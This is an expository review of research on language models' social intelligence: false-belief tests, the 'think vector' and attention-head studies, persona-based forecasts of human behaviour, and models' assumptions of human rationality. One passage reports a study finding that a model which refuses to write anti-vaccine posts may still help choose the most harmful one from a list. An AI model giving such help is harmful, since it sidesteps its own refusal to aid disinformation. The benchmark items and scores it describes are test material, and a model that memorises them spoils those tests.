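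Developers can search the training text for copies of test questions and remove them. Gopher's developers removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests, but such a search can miss reworded or translated questions. Ivanova and colleagues tried to keep EWoK out of training text altogether. They put the items behind an access form, locked the templates with a password, and required anyone who trained a model on the items to say so. They admit that these measures aren't foolproof. Because a program fills in the names and objects, they can also produce new versions that no model has seen.

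A milder problem arises when the training text contains many questions like the test's but none from the test itself. The model then learns the format, much as BERT learned what right answers look like. The question-and-answer material that Olmo 3's developers added before post-training could have had this effect. Gopher's SocialIQA score rose from 50.2% to 57.5% when Hoffmann and colleagues put 64 solved examples before each question. Gopher can't have learned much about people from 64 examples, so it had probably learned what kind of answer was marked correct.

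Small changes in question format and scoring also affect a model's score. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a smaller version of Gopher on SocialIQA and got from 43.9% to 48.5%, depending on the layout of the question and the scoring formula. On HellaSwag the range was 50.8% to 70.5%. The 4.6-point range on SocialIQA is larger than the roughly three points that separated Wettig and colleagues' models in the comparison of web pages. Wettig and colleagues tested all their models in the same way, so their comparison is still fair, but comparing their scores with those from another study would be of little use.

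Changing the names in a test can change a model's score. Ivanova and colleagues made five versions of EWoK with different people, objects and places. The scores of two small models varied by about seven points between versions, while people's scores varied by less than two. EWoK was new, so the models can't have memorised some versions and not others. Their scores changed because of details that are irrelevant to the knowledge being tested, such as whether politeness shows respect.

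### Knowing a norm and using it

A model's written answers sometimes suggest less knowledge than its probabilities do. MPT-7B, a small model in the EWoK study, scored 73% when the researchers compared probabilities. They also asked it to rate each combination from 1 to 5, and counted its ratings as correct only if the sensible combination got the higher one. It scored 2% on this test because it usually gave both combinations the same number. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78% with the first method and 59% with the second. A small base model may therefore answer poorly because it didn't follow the instructions.

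With today's assistants, the more worrying failure is the reverse, where a model can state a norm but doesn't act on it. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to message Priya for last month's sales figures, and mentions that she is back today after her father's funeral. If asked whether the message should acknowledge the funeral, almost any current model would say yes. But without that question, the same model might write a brisk request for the figures by noon that doesn't mention the funeral. The manager's request doesn't signal that a social judgement is wanted or offer a good one to choose from, as a multiple-choice question does.

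The drop from 94.5% on single-choice questions to about 75% for the best model on all of SoMBench is consistent with this gap but doesn't prove it. Harder formats can cause mistakes for other reasons, such as long texts or several correct answers.

Testing whether models use what they know requires longer exchanges. In Sotopia, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2023, two participants play characters with private goals, such as a seller who wants a high price and a friend who wants a bargain. Each participant can be a person or a model. The researchers score the whole conversation, including whether each character reached the goal, kept any secrets, followed social rules and preserved the relationship. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did.

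GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that result is a poor guide to current models. *SocialArena* (2026), a newer benchmark, defines social intelligence broadly as the ability to interact with people, including understanding their thoughts and emotions and handling relationships. According to the paper, how well current models do this is still an open question.

Conversations are also harder to grade than multiple-choice questions. If Priya sends a curt reply, the assistant's message may have been tactless, or she may be tired. Sotopia used GPT-4 as a judge alongside human raters because reading thousands of conversations is slow. But a model that would ignore a funeral in its own message may also miss that mistake when grading another model's message.

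## Tracking what other people believe

Suppose a colleague moved the sales figures to a new folder while Priya was away, without telling her. An assistant that knows about the move should still expect her to look in the old folder first. Psychologists test the ability to track other people's beliefs with the false-belief test. It tells a story in which an object is moved without a character seeing, then asks where the character will look for it. Most research on theory of mind in language models uses some version of this test. Many models now score very well, but high scores are easy to misinterpret.

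### Sean, Anna and the book

For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote a story in which Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. While he is in the kitchen getting food, Anna moves the book to the basket. When Sean comes back and wants to read, he should look in the box, because he falsely believes the book is still there.

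The story also has a true-belief version, in which Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen. When he comes back, he should look in the basket. This version is essential because a model that always names the object's first location gets every false-belief story right without using any information about what Sean saw, but gets every true-belief version wrong.

Trott and colleagues wrote 12 such stories in 16 versions each, 192 in all. The versions vary whether Sean sees the move and the order in which the story mentions the two places. They also vary the unfinished last sentence, which is either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The model's answer depends on which place it considers the more probable next word:

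log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

A positive result counts as "box" and a negative one as "basket".

### A bag of popcorn

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started a dispute in early 2023 by reporting that GPT-3.5 could solve false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. The study, published in 2024, compared 11 models. GPT-4 did best, solving 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks by hand, so that the models couldn't have memorised them.

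In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed one or two details of the story at a time. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" after each change.

| Change to the story | "Chocolate" |
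|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Sam has no good reason to expect chocolate in any of the altered stories. Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

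Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and built eight true-belief scenarios from them, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Ullman's paper argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a times table, and it would be wrong to average the results and call it 99% good at multiplication.

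That is a fair argument, but a model can fail for more than one reason. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Such a model may be able to reason about beliefs but lack some common sense about plastic bags, though it will be wrong about what Sam believes whatever the cause.

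Kosinski also argued that either models that pass have theory of mind, or psychologists should stop trusting the tests they have given to children for decades. Ullman rejects this choice, because a test can be valid for people but not for machines if the two reach the answer in different ways. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, similarly ask for experiments that rule out simpler explanations, such as learning by association, as researchers who study animal minds have long tried to do.

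*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a later study that compared models with 1,907 people, shows why such controls matter. GPT-4 matched or beat people at identifying false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to detect a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2, a weaker model, did better than people on the faux pas test. But when the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the remark was hurtful, they found that Llama 2's advantage was illusory. The model may have tended to assume that people don't know things, which is the right assumption in a faux pas story.

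### How much can language alone explain?

Trott and colleagues were mainly interested in people. Some psychologists think children learn about beliefs partly from language, for instance by hearing verbs such as "know" and "think". A language model lacks a child's social experience, so its performance on the test shows what exposure to language could teach in principle.

GPT-3 chose the right place in 74.5% of the 192 stories, and people did so in 82.7% of their answers. GPT-3's log odds did not account for the full effect of Sean's presence on people's answers. Trott and colleagues concluded that models can learn some sensitivity to false beliefs from language, but that people must also rely on something else, which could be innate or come from experience beyond language.

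People outscored GPT-3 only after Trott and colleagues excluded nearly half of their 1,156 participants, mostly for failing questions about where the object really was. Before any exclusions, people scored 55.8%. With only the answers that named neither place removed, they scored 73.1%, still slightly below GPT-3. Attentive adults are the fairer comparison, but the gap is less certain because it depends on these exclusions.

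The model had also learned from more than text, because OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. When the models had to produce the word themselves, it scored 73.4%, compared with 60.4% for the base version of the same size. GPT-3 was also trained on over 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a child could learn the same thing from the amount of language children hear.

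In a follow-up, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gave the same stories to 41 open models. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4%, not far above guessing, and the best was again 74.5%. Models ten times larger scored about 8 percentage points higher. What the character had seen affected every model's answers far less than it affected people's. The study left out the leading commercial models, which would probably do better but whose training text is secret.

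People, like a typical model, were more likely to name the old location after "thinks" than after a phrase such as "looks for". People fell almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models on the size of this effect. So patterns in language could be enough to teach people this habit, even if those patterns can't explain everything people know about beliefs.

### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) looked more closely at the word "thinks" in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. They tested 17 open models from six families on the 192 stories and reported results for false and true beliefs separately. The word "thinks" helped models on false-belief stories but hurt them on the matching true-belief stories. The phrase "goes to get" had the opposite effect.

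The table shows the scores of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main pretraining run, before any post-training. Each figure covers 48 stories, and guessing would score 50%.

| Story and last sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
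| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

Judged on false-belief stories alone, the largest model looks excellent, scoring 83% and 98%. On the matching true-belief stories, it scored 75% with "goes to get" but only 35% with "thinks", which is below the 50% expected from guessing. In about two thirds of the true-belief stories with "thinks", the model predicts that Sean thinks the book is in the box, even though he watched Anna move it to the basket.

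The counts behind the percentages suggest that the model's answers depend heavily on whether Sean saw the move. With "goes to get", the model named the old place in 40 of 48 stories when Sean had been away and in 12 of 48 when he had watched. With "thinks", those counts rose to 47 and 31. "Thinks" therefore raises the odds of the old place about ninefold when Sean had been away and more than fivefold when he had watched, as if the word itself meant that he was wrong.

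The 35% therefore shows that part of the 98% comes from a habit that happens to give the right answer. This habit would make a model least reliable in ordinary life, where people are usually right about where they left their book. It could also distort a model's judgement of what a rival leader believes.

Models could plausibly learn the habit from how people use the word "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually isn't sure that Bo did, or knows that Bo didn't. A speaker who knew that Bo had gone would say "Alex knows". So "thinks" often signals that a belief doesn't match the facts. This resembles reporting bias, since people seldom write that somebody thinks something obviously true. Novels might strengthen the association, though nobody has tested this. A novelist who writes that a husband thinks his wife is at work has often just shown the reader that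 she isn't.

Among the 17 models, the larger ones did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief stories. Young children show the opposite pattern. In the original study from the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Children have to learn that people can hold false beliefs, which large models seem to expect too often. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller than in the models.

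### Grammar comes first

The developers of OLMo 2 published its training text and copies of the model saved throughout training, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could follow both abilities as they developed. They measured grammar with minimal pairs, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. OLMo 2 scored above 80% on these after 0.05% of its pretraining text, but it took 12.5% of the text to do better than chance on the false-belief test.

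Grammar scores then stayed high, while scores on the belief stories fluctuated. As training went on, the scores for false and true beliefs moved apart, then barely changed during midtraining. The habit was already there before anyone trained the model to be an assistant, which is evidence about where it comes from.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text for the 192 stories to rule out contamination and found none. But the text probably contains many other stories with the same plot, since the false-belief test is famous. A large model could have learned both that "thinks" suggests a mistake and that a story with two people, two containers and a moved object usually ends with someone looking in the wrong place. To separate the effects of these two patterns, researchers would have to train a model on text without such stories, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest as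 a next step.

Post-training changed the pattern but did not remove it. Across the model families, instruction training partly corrected the models' weakness on false-belief stories that use the phrase "goes to get". In OLMo 2, post-training improved the smaller models' scores on false beliefs but clearly lowered the largest model's score on true beliefs.

### Adding and removing a "think vector"

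The scores show that "thinks" goes together with certain answers. To find out whether the model's internal representation of the word causes them, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the model's internal activity directly. They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after instruction training, because the last sentence made a particularly large difference to its answers. A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. The experiment had four steps:

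1. They took pairs of stories that were identical except that one ended with "thinks" and the other with "goes to get".
2. They ran the model on both and recorded the numbers for the last token before the answer, in several middle layers.
3. They subtracted the "goes to get" numbers from the "thinks" numbers. The differences from eleven of the twelve scenarios gave them a "think vector".
4. They ran the model on stories from the twelfth scenario and added the vector to its activity, or subtracted it, before the model chose a place.

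In symbols, the last step is:

new activity = old activity + λ × think vector

Here λ is 1 to add the vector and −1 to subtract it. Leaving one scenario out each time meant the vector contained nothing about the story being tested.

Adding the vector to "goes to get" stories made the model behave as if it had read "thinks". Its accuracy rose when Sean had a false belief and fell when he had a true one, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effects. In true-belief stories that contained "thinks", subtracting the vector raised accuracy. Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because the word and the vector together disrupted the model.

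This is stronger evidence than the scores, because the text of each story stayed the same and only the model's internal activity changed. But one of the two sentences describes an action ("goes to get") and the other a state of mind ("thinks"), so the vector may capture that contrast as well as the hint that somebody is wrong. Trying other verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes", would help show whether it does.

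### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The think vector accounts for some of the mistakes, but the model must also do something right to distinguish the Sean who watched from the Sean who was in the kitchen. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the parts of a model that do this. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

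The researchers ran the model on two stories that differed in one respect, copied the output of a single attention head from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. Two largely separate groups of heads affected the answer. The first group, in layers 29 to 35, responds to whether the character's belief still matches the world. The second, mostly in later layers, retrieves the name of the right place.

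Sahin and colleagues then tried two tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, somebody takes a photograph, the scene changes, and the model has to say what the photograph shows. The other used the programming language Python, where a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list gives the new values. The pattern of important heads in the first group was very similar for all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.90 between beliefs and code.

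The signal also transferred between tasks. The researchers recorded how activity in 22 of these heads changed when a photograph went out of date, then added that change while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This shifted the answers at least as much as the equivalent change from belief stories did (23.2 against 20.9 in the model's raw scores for each word). A change recorded from code shifted them less, by 15.6. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief signal having only 36% of the code signal's effect on the code task.

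So the model seems to treat Sean's belief partly as an out-of-date record, like an old photograph. That works for this test. People appear to treat beliefs and photographs differently, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. It would probably need to in harder cases. For example, if Dana's sister believes that Dana doesn't care about her, that belief isn't a record of any earlier state of the world.

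### Understanding what people imply

When Dana turns up late with flowers, her sister might say, "Oh, you remembered." To recognize the reproach, Dana has to work out what her sister believes and wants her to understand. Linguists call this kind of understanding pragmatics. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Emergent Social World Models* whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for pragmatics as for tracking beliefs.

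They first gave 48 open models 22 tests of theory of mind and 16 of pragmatics. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. General skill with language is unlikely to fully explain this, because a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its results on grammar and on simple logical relations between sentences did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience to run a causal test. They gave 20 of the models stories that required reasoning about minds and similar stories that didn't, such as one about an outdated printed bus timetable. They then found the units (single numbers in the model's activity) that differed most between the two kinds of story, set them to zero, and repeated the tests. These units never made up more than 1% of the total. As a control, they did the same with an equal number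 of units that had hardly differed between the two kinds of story.

Switching off the belief-related units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the control units did, but it did not reliably lower scores on general language. These results are consistent with theory of mind and pragmatics sharing machinery, but the extra drop was small. On the scale of the study's statistical model, theory of mind scores fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than with the control units switched off. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07.

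An important prediction also failed. If the units were specifically social, switching them off should hurt pragmatics more than general language. The estimated difference was 0.17 in that direction, but its 95% interval ran from −0.07 to 0.41, so there may be no difference. The units found with stories about what speakers mean should have mattered most for pragmatics, but they did not have the expected effect.

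Switching the units off also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where as a text describes changes. This fits well with what Sahin and colleagues found. Models may use the same mechanisms for beliefs and for implied meaning, but some of these mechanisms probably track the state of things in general, including where the book is.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding answers that a program can check. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether this makes the models harder to confuse. They wrote new stories with alterations like Ullman's, in case newer models had seen the originals in training, and put 14 questions about the new stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini.

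Ten of the questions concerned changes such as a label the character can't read or a friend who has revealed what is in the box. Claude scored 10 points out of 10 on these when it reasoned first and 7 when it didn't. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes because the label would override his memory, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social ability.

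Almost every model failed the other four questions. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it on the suitcase when he comes home. Claude listed the events correctly but called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think a reader has to picture the room to see what has changed. The familiar plot may matter more, since Claude recognised it and gave the answer that usually goes with it. Newer models may well get such questions right.

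These results seem to conflict with those of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who found that reasoning versions of open models did better on false-belief stories with "thinks" but worse on those with "goes to get" and on true-belief stories. The difference is partly due to method. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared next-word probabilities, so they measured how reasoning training changes a model's immediate guess, before it can write out any reasoning. De Haan and colleagues tested the answer after deliberation, so Claude could go back over the shoebox story and notice that Jake had written the label.

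But deliberation doesn't always remove the tendency to expect false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier study that gave models reworded stories like Sean's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini set to reason for a shorter or longer time.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no separate reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
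| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

More reasoning raised o3-mini's score on false beliefs from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its score on true beliefs by the same amount, so its average didn't change. Someone who looked only at the false-belief scores would have seen a dramatic improvement in theory of mind. More reasoning improved o1's score on true beliefs, so the loss isn't inevitable. The two studies are consistent if reasoning helps a model apply the story's information about what a character knows, but also helps it recognise a false-belief plot and follow the usual ending.

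Rewarding a model for correct answers to such stories can make this worse. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of three theory-of-mind tests. They gave it a reward of 1 for each right answer and a small bonus for the right format. Scores on the tests used in training rose steeply. On OpenToM, a test the model hadn't trained on, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step.

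One of the tests asked about nested beliefs, from what Anna thinks to what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks. The untrained model scored 65.8% on the simplest questions and 34.2% on the most deeply nested. After training on only the first three levels, it scored 73.3% on the first level and 94.2% on the fourth. A model that understood beliefs would be unlikely to do best on the hardest questions. Sarangi and Salam think the model had learned regularities in the templates that generated the stories.

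The new skill also depended on the form of the question. After training on conversations that people join and leave, the model's score on two-choice questions about false beliefs rose from 27% to 91.5%. Half or more of that rise could have come from learning which kind of answer is usually right, since choosing the opposite answer every time would have raised the score from 27% to 73%. When the model had to list everyone in the same kind of conversation who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43% before training. Larger models might learn something more general from the same rewards.

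## Predicting what ordinary people will do

In a false-belief test, the story determines where Sean will look for his book. In most real situations, the facts determine much less about what people will do, and people who know the same facts often act differently. To predict how shoppers will react to a price rise, a model has to estimate how many will complain but pay, how many will switch brands and how many won't notice. Researchers and companies already collect such estimates with persona prompts, which ask a model to answer as a described person, group or state.

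### Averages, spreads and individuals

Suppose a council plans to close a street to cars. It asks ten residents to rate the plan from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and also asks a model to answer as each of them. The answers here are invented.

| | Ten answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Model | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

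The standard deviation measures how far the answers typically lie from their average. The model gets the average exactly right but understates the spread, so a council that relied on it would be unprepared for how furious people were at the public meeting.

Predicting what each resident will say is harder still. If the council shuffled the ten real answers and assigned them to residents at random, the average and the spread would still be exactly right, but the list would be useless for finding out what the woman at number 12 thinks. A model can also rank the residents correctly, from most hostile to most supportive, while scoring all of them a point too high. People often cite success at one of these three tasks as if it showed success at all of them.

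### Forecasting experiments

Models have done best at predicting averages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without the message, and subtracted one average from the other. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

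The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. It also did well on studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended, so contamination can't explain its accuracy. On a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations between its predictions and the actual results were lower, but so were expert forecasters'.

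A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects were the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 similarly predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley, so it is better at choosing between two messages than at deciding whether either is worth printing. One possible reason is that the model processes every word of a message, while many real participants skim it. It may also have learned from fiction, where characters react strongly to whatever has just happened in front of them, though nobody has tested whether that contributes.

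Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. The researchers also tested a way to misuse this forecasting ability. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts may still help someone pick the most harmful one from a list.

Other studies suggest that models predict simple effects better than complicated ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an invented example, a main effect would be that an apology makes people more forgiving, and an interaction would be that it works on friends but not on strangers. A lot of everyday social knowledge is about interactions.

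### Guessing the answers to a personality test

In August 2026, news sites reported that GPT-4 could predict human thoughts. The study behind the headlines, "Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models" (Monsa, Zohar and Arzy, *iScience*), tested something narrower. GPT-4 wrote one personality questionnaire from the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and another from an astrology textbook. It then estimated the average answer to each question before 600 people filled in both questionnaires.

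TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that GPT-4's estimates of the average answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the real averages for psychiatric questions and 0.85 for astrological ones. GPT-4 also estimated which answers would go together, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.69, respectively.

The better result for astrology shows that predicting average answers accurately proves little. A model can predict that more people will say they are loyal to their friends than that they enjoy humiliating strangers, without any information about how one person differs from another. GPT-4 even produced personality questions from the manual for a Bosch oven. The researchers warn that predicting average answers doesn't establish that a questionnaire measures individual personality.

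Estimating which answers go together requires more knowledge of people, such as whether those who worry a lot also tend to be tidy. Models are good at this too. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialised system all beat the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts.

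### Centaur

The models discussed so far had only general training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained one, Centaur, specifically to predict human choices. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on this text. They scored the model only on the words that recorded participants' responses, so it learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions.

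They then tested Centaur on participants whose data hadn't been used to train it. The average penalty per choice, calculated as in the example of Dana's flowers, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for each kind of experiment. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Llama nearly matched the psychologists' models before it was trained on any of these experiments in the new format, and the extra training put it ahead of them in all but one experiment.

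Centaur also predicted people well in some situations that differed from its training. It had been trained on a game told as a story about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people well when the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets. It predicted people's answers better than Llama did in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training. In a test closer to social knowledge, Centaur correctly predicted human players' moves in simple economic games 64% of the time, but an artificial player's only 35% of the time. The people in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict.

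In the main test, Centaur saw everything a participant had done so far before it predicted the next choice. Someone who has pressed the left button forty times will probably press it again, and a model can predict that without knowing much about people. It is harder to play a whole game as a person would, with each move depending on the model's own earlier moves. Binz and colleagues tested this on three games, and Centaur behaved much like people. In one game, it also predicted the spread of behavior, reproducing the mixture of strategies found among the participants.

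*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) got worse results. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. In another, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes occasionally. Centaur hadn't trained on this task, and it stuck to old rules more than people do. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better.

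Centaur learned mostly from choices about buttons, points and cards. Its success is good evidence that a language model can learn regularities in human choice from records of choices, but weaker evidence about whether the model could predict how Dana's sister will react to an apology.

### Too sensible by half

Without such training, models tend to make a particular mistake about people. Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth more on average:

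expected value = 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

Many people take the $40. They also buy lottery tickets, which cost more than they pay out on average, and they don't do either consistently.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared models with people on 9,831 choices of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. The models predicted what a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how strongly their predictions correlated with people's real choices and with the option that had the higher expected value.

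| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| People | | 0.48 |

Reasoning before answering brought the predictions a little closer to people's actual choices, but much closer to the options with the higher expected value. GPT-4o apparently worked out which option was worth more and assumed that people would do the same. A model that reasoned first also gave the same answer every time, so it would predict that everyone accepts a gamble that only 60% of people accept. Without reasoning first, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the stated probabilities in some cases.

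The results were similar when the models made their own choices instead of predicting someone else's. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions became less rational and matched people's choices better.

People make a related mistake about each other. In an earlier experiment, people ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes one red sweet over a blue and a green one together probably likes red a lot, but taking a red sweet when nothing else is on offer is no evidence of this. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes choosers mostly pick what they value most. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's, but this fell to 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks instead of sweets.

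So GPT-4o, like us, assumes that other people know what they want and choose accordingly, although people often don't. Researchers could therefore mistake simulated answers for realistic ones, because the answers match how they expect people to behave. They can find the error only by comparing the answers with real choices.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices in the gambles, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would have done worse than a human forecaster. They cite earlier research in which people also expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were. They suggest that the models' error might come from training text, because editors remove mistakes and bad logic from books and articles before publication. This would be similar to reporting bias, but they didn't test this explanation. The large effect of step-by-step reasoning suggests that training text is at most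 part of the cause.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. Two of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, reason before answering. Most of the five models did better than people, and some came close to the best possible performance.

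Some language models bet differently from people in a task where a coin lies in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour. With six red boxes and four blue, people often bet about a quarter of their points, and they bet more as the odds improved. O4-mini and DeepSeek R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. This does well on average, because if a player with 100 points wins or loses the stake, betting 90 on red gains an average of 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90 = 18 points, while betting 25 gains only 5. But betting 90 also loses nearly everything four times out of ten, which most people would rather avoid. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet too little, usually less than 30%, and scored below people. The study measured the models' own choices rather than their predictions of other people's, but anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for a person is relying on the model's own choices.

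Results from later tests are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models with no special instructions consistently maximised expected gains and showed little of the usual human dislike of losses. Asking a model to act afraid changed its choices a great deal, sometimes for a strange reason. One model reasoned that the gamble was worth taking but that it would refuse because the user wanted to see fear. Changing the model's internal activity directly, much as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with their "think vector", had smaller and less reliable effects that looked more human. The model became more cautious but still took a gamble's value into account.

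Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments from psychology and economics on several generations of models. On tasks that depend on preferences, such as how much risk to accept, more advanced models answered more like people. On tasks that depend on beliefs, such as how far to revise an estimate after new evidence, the advanced models often gave the rational answer. Whether models become less human as they improve therefore depends on the task. The results on preferences disagree with *Sparks of Rationality*, which may be because the two studies used different models or tasks.

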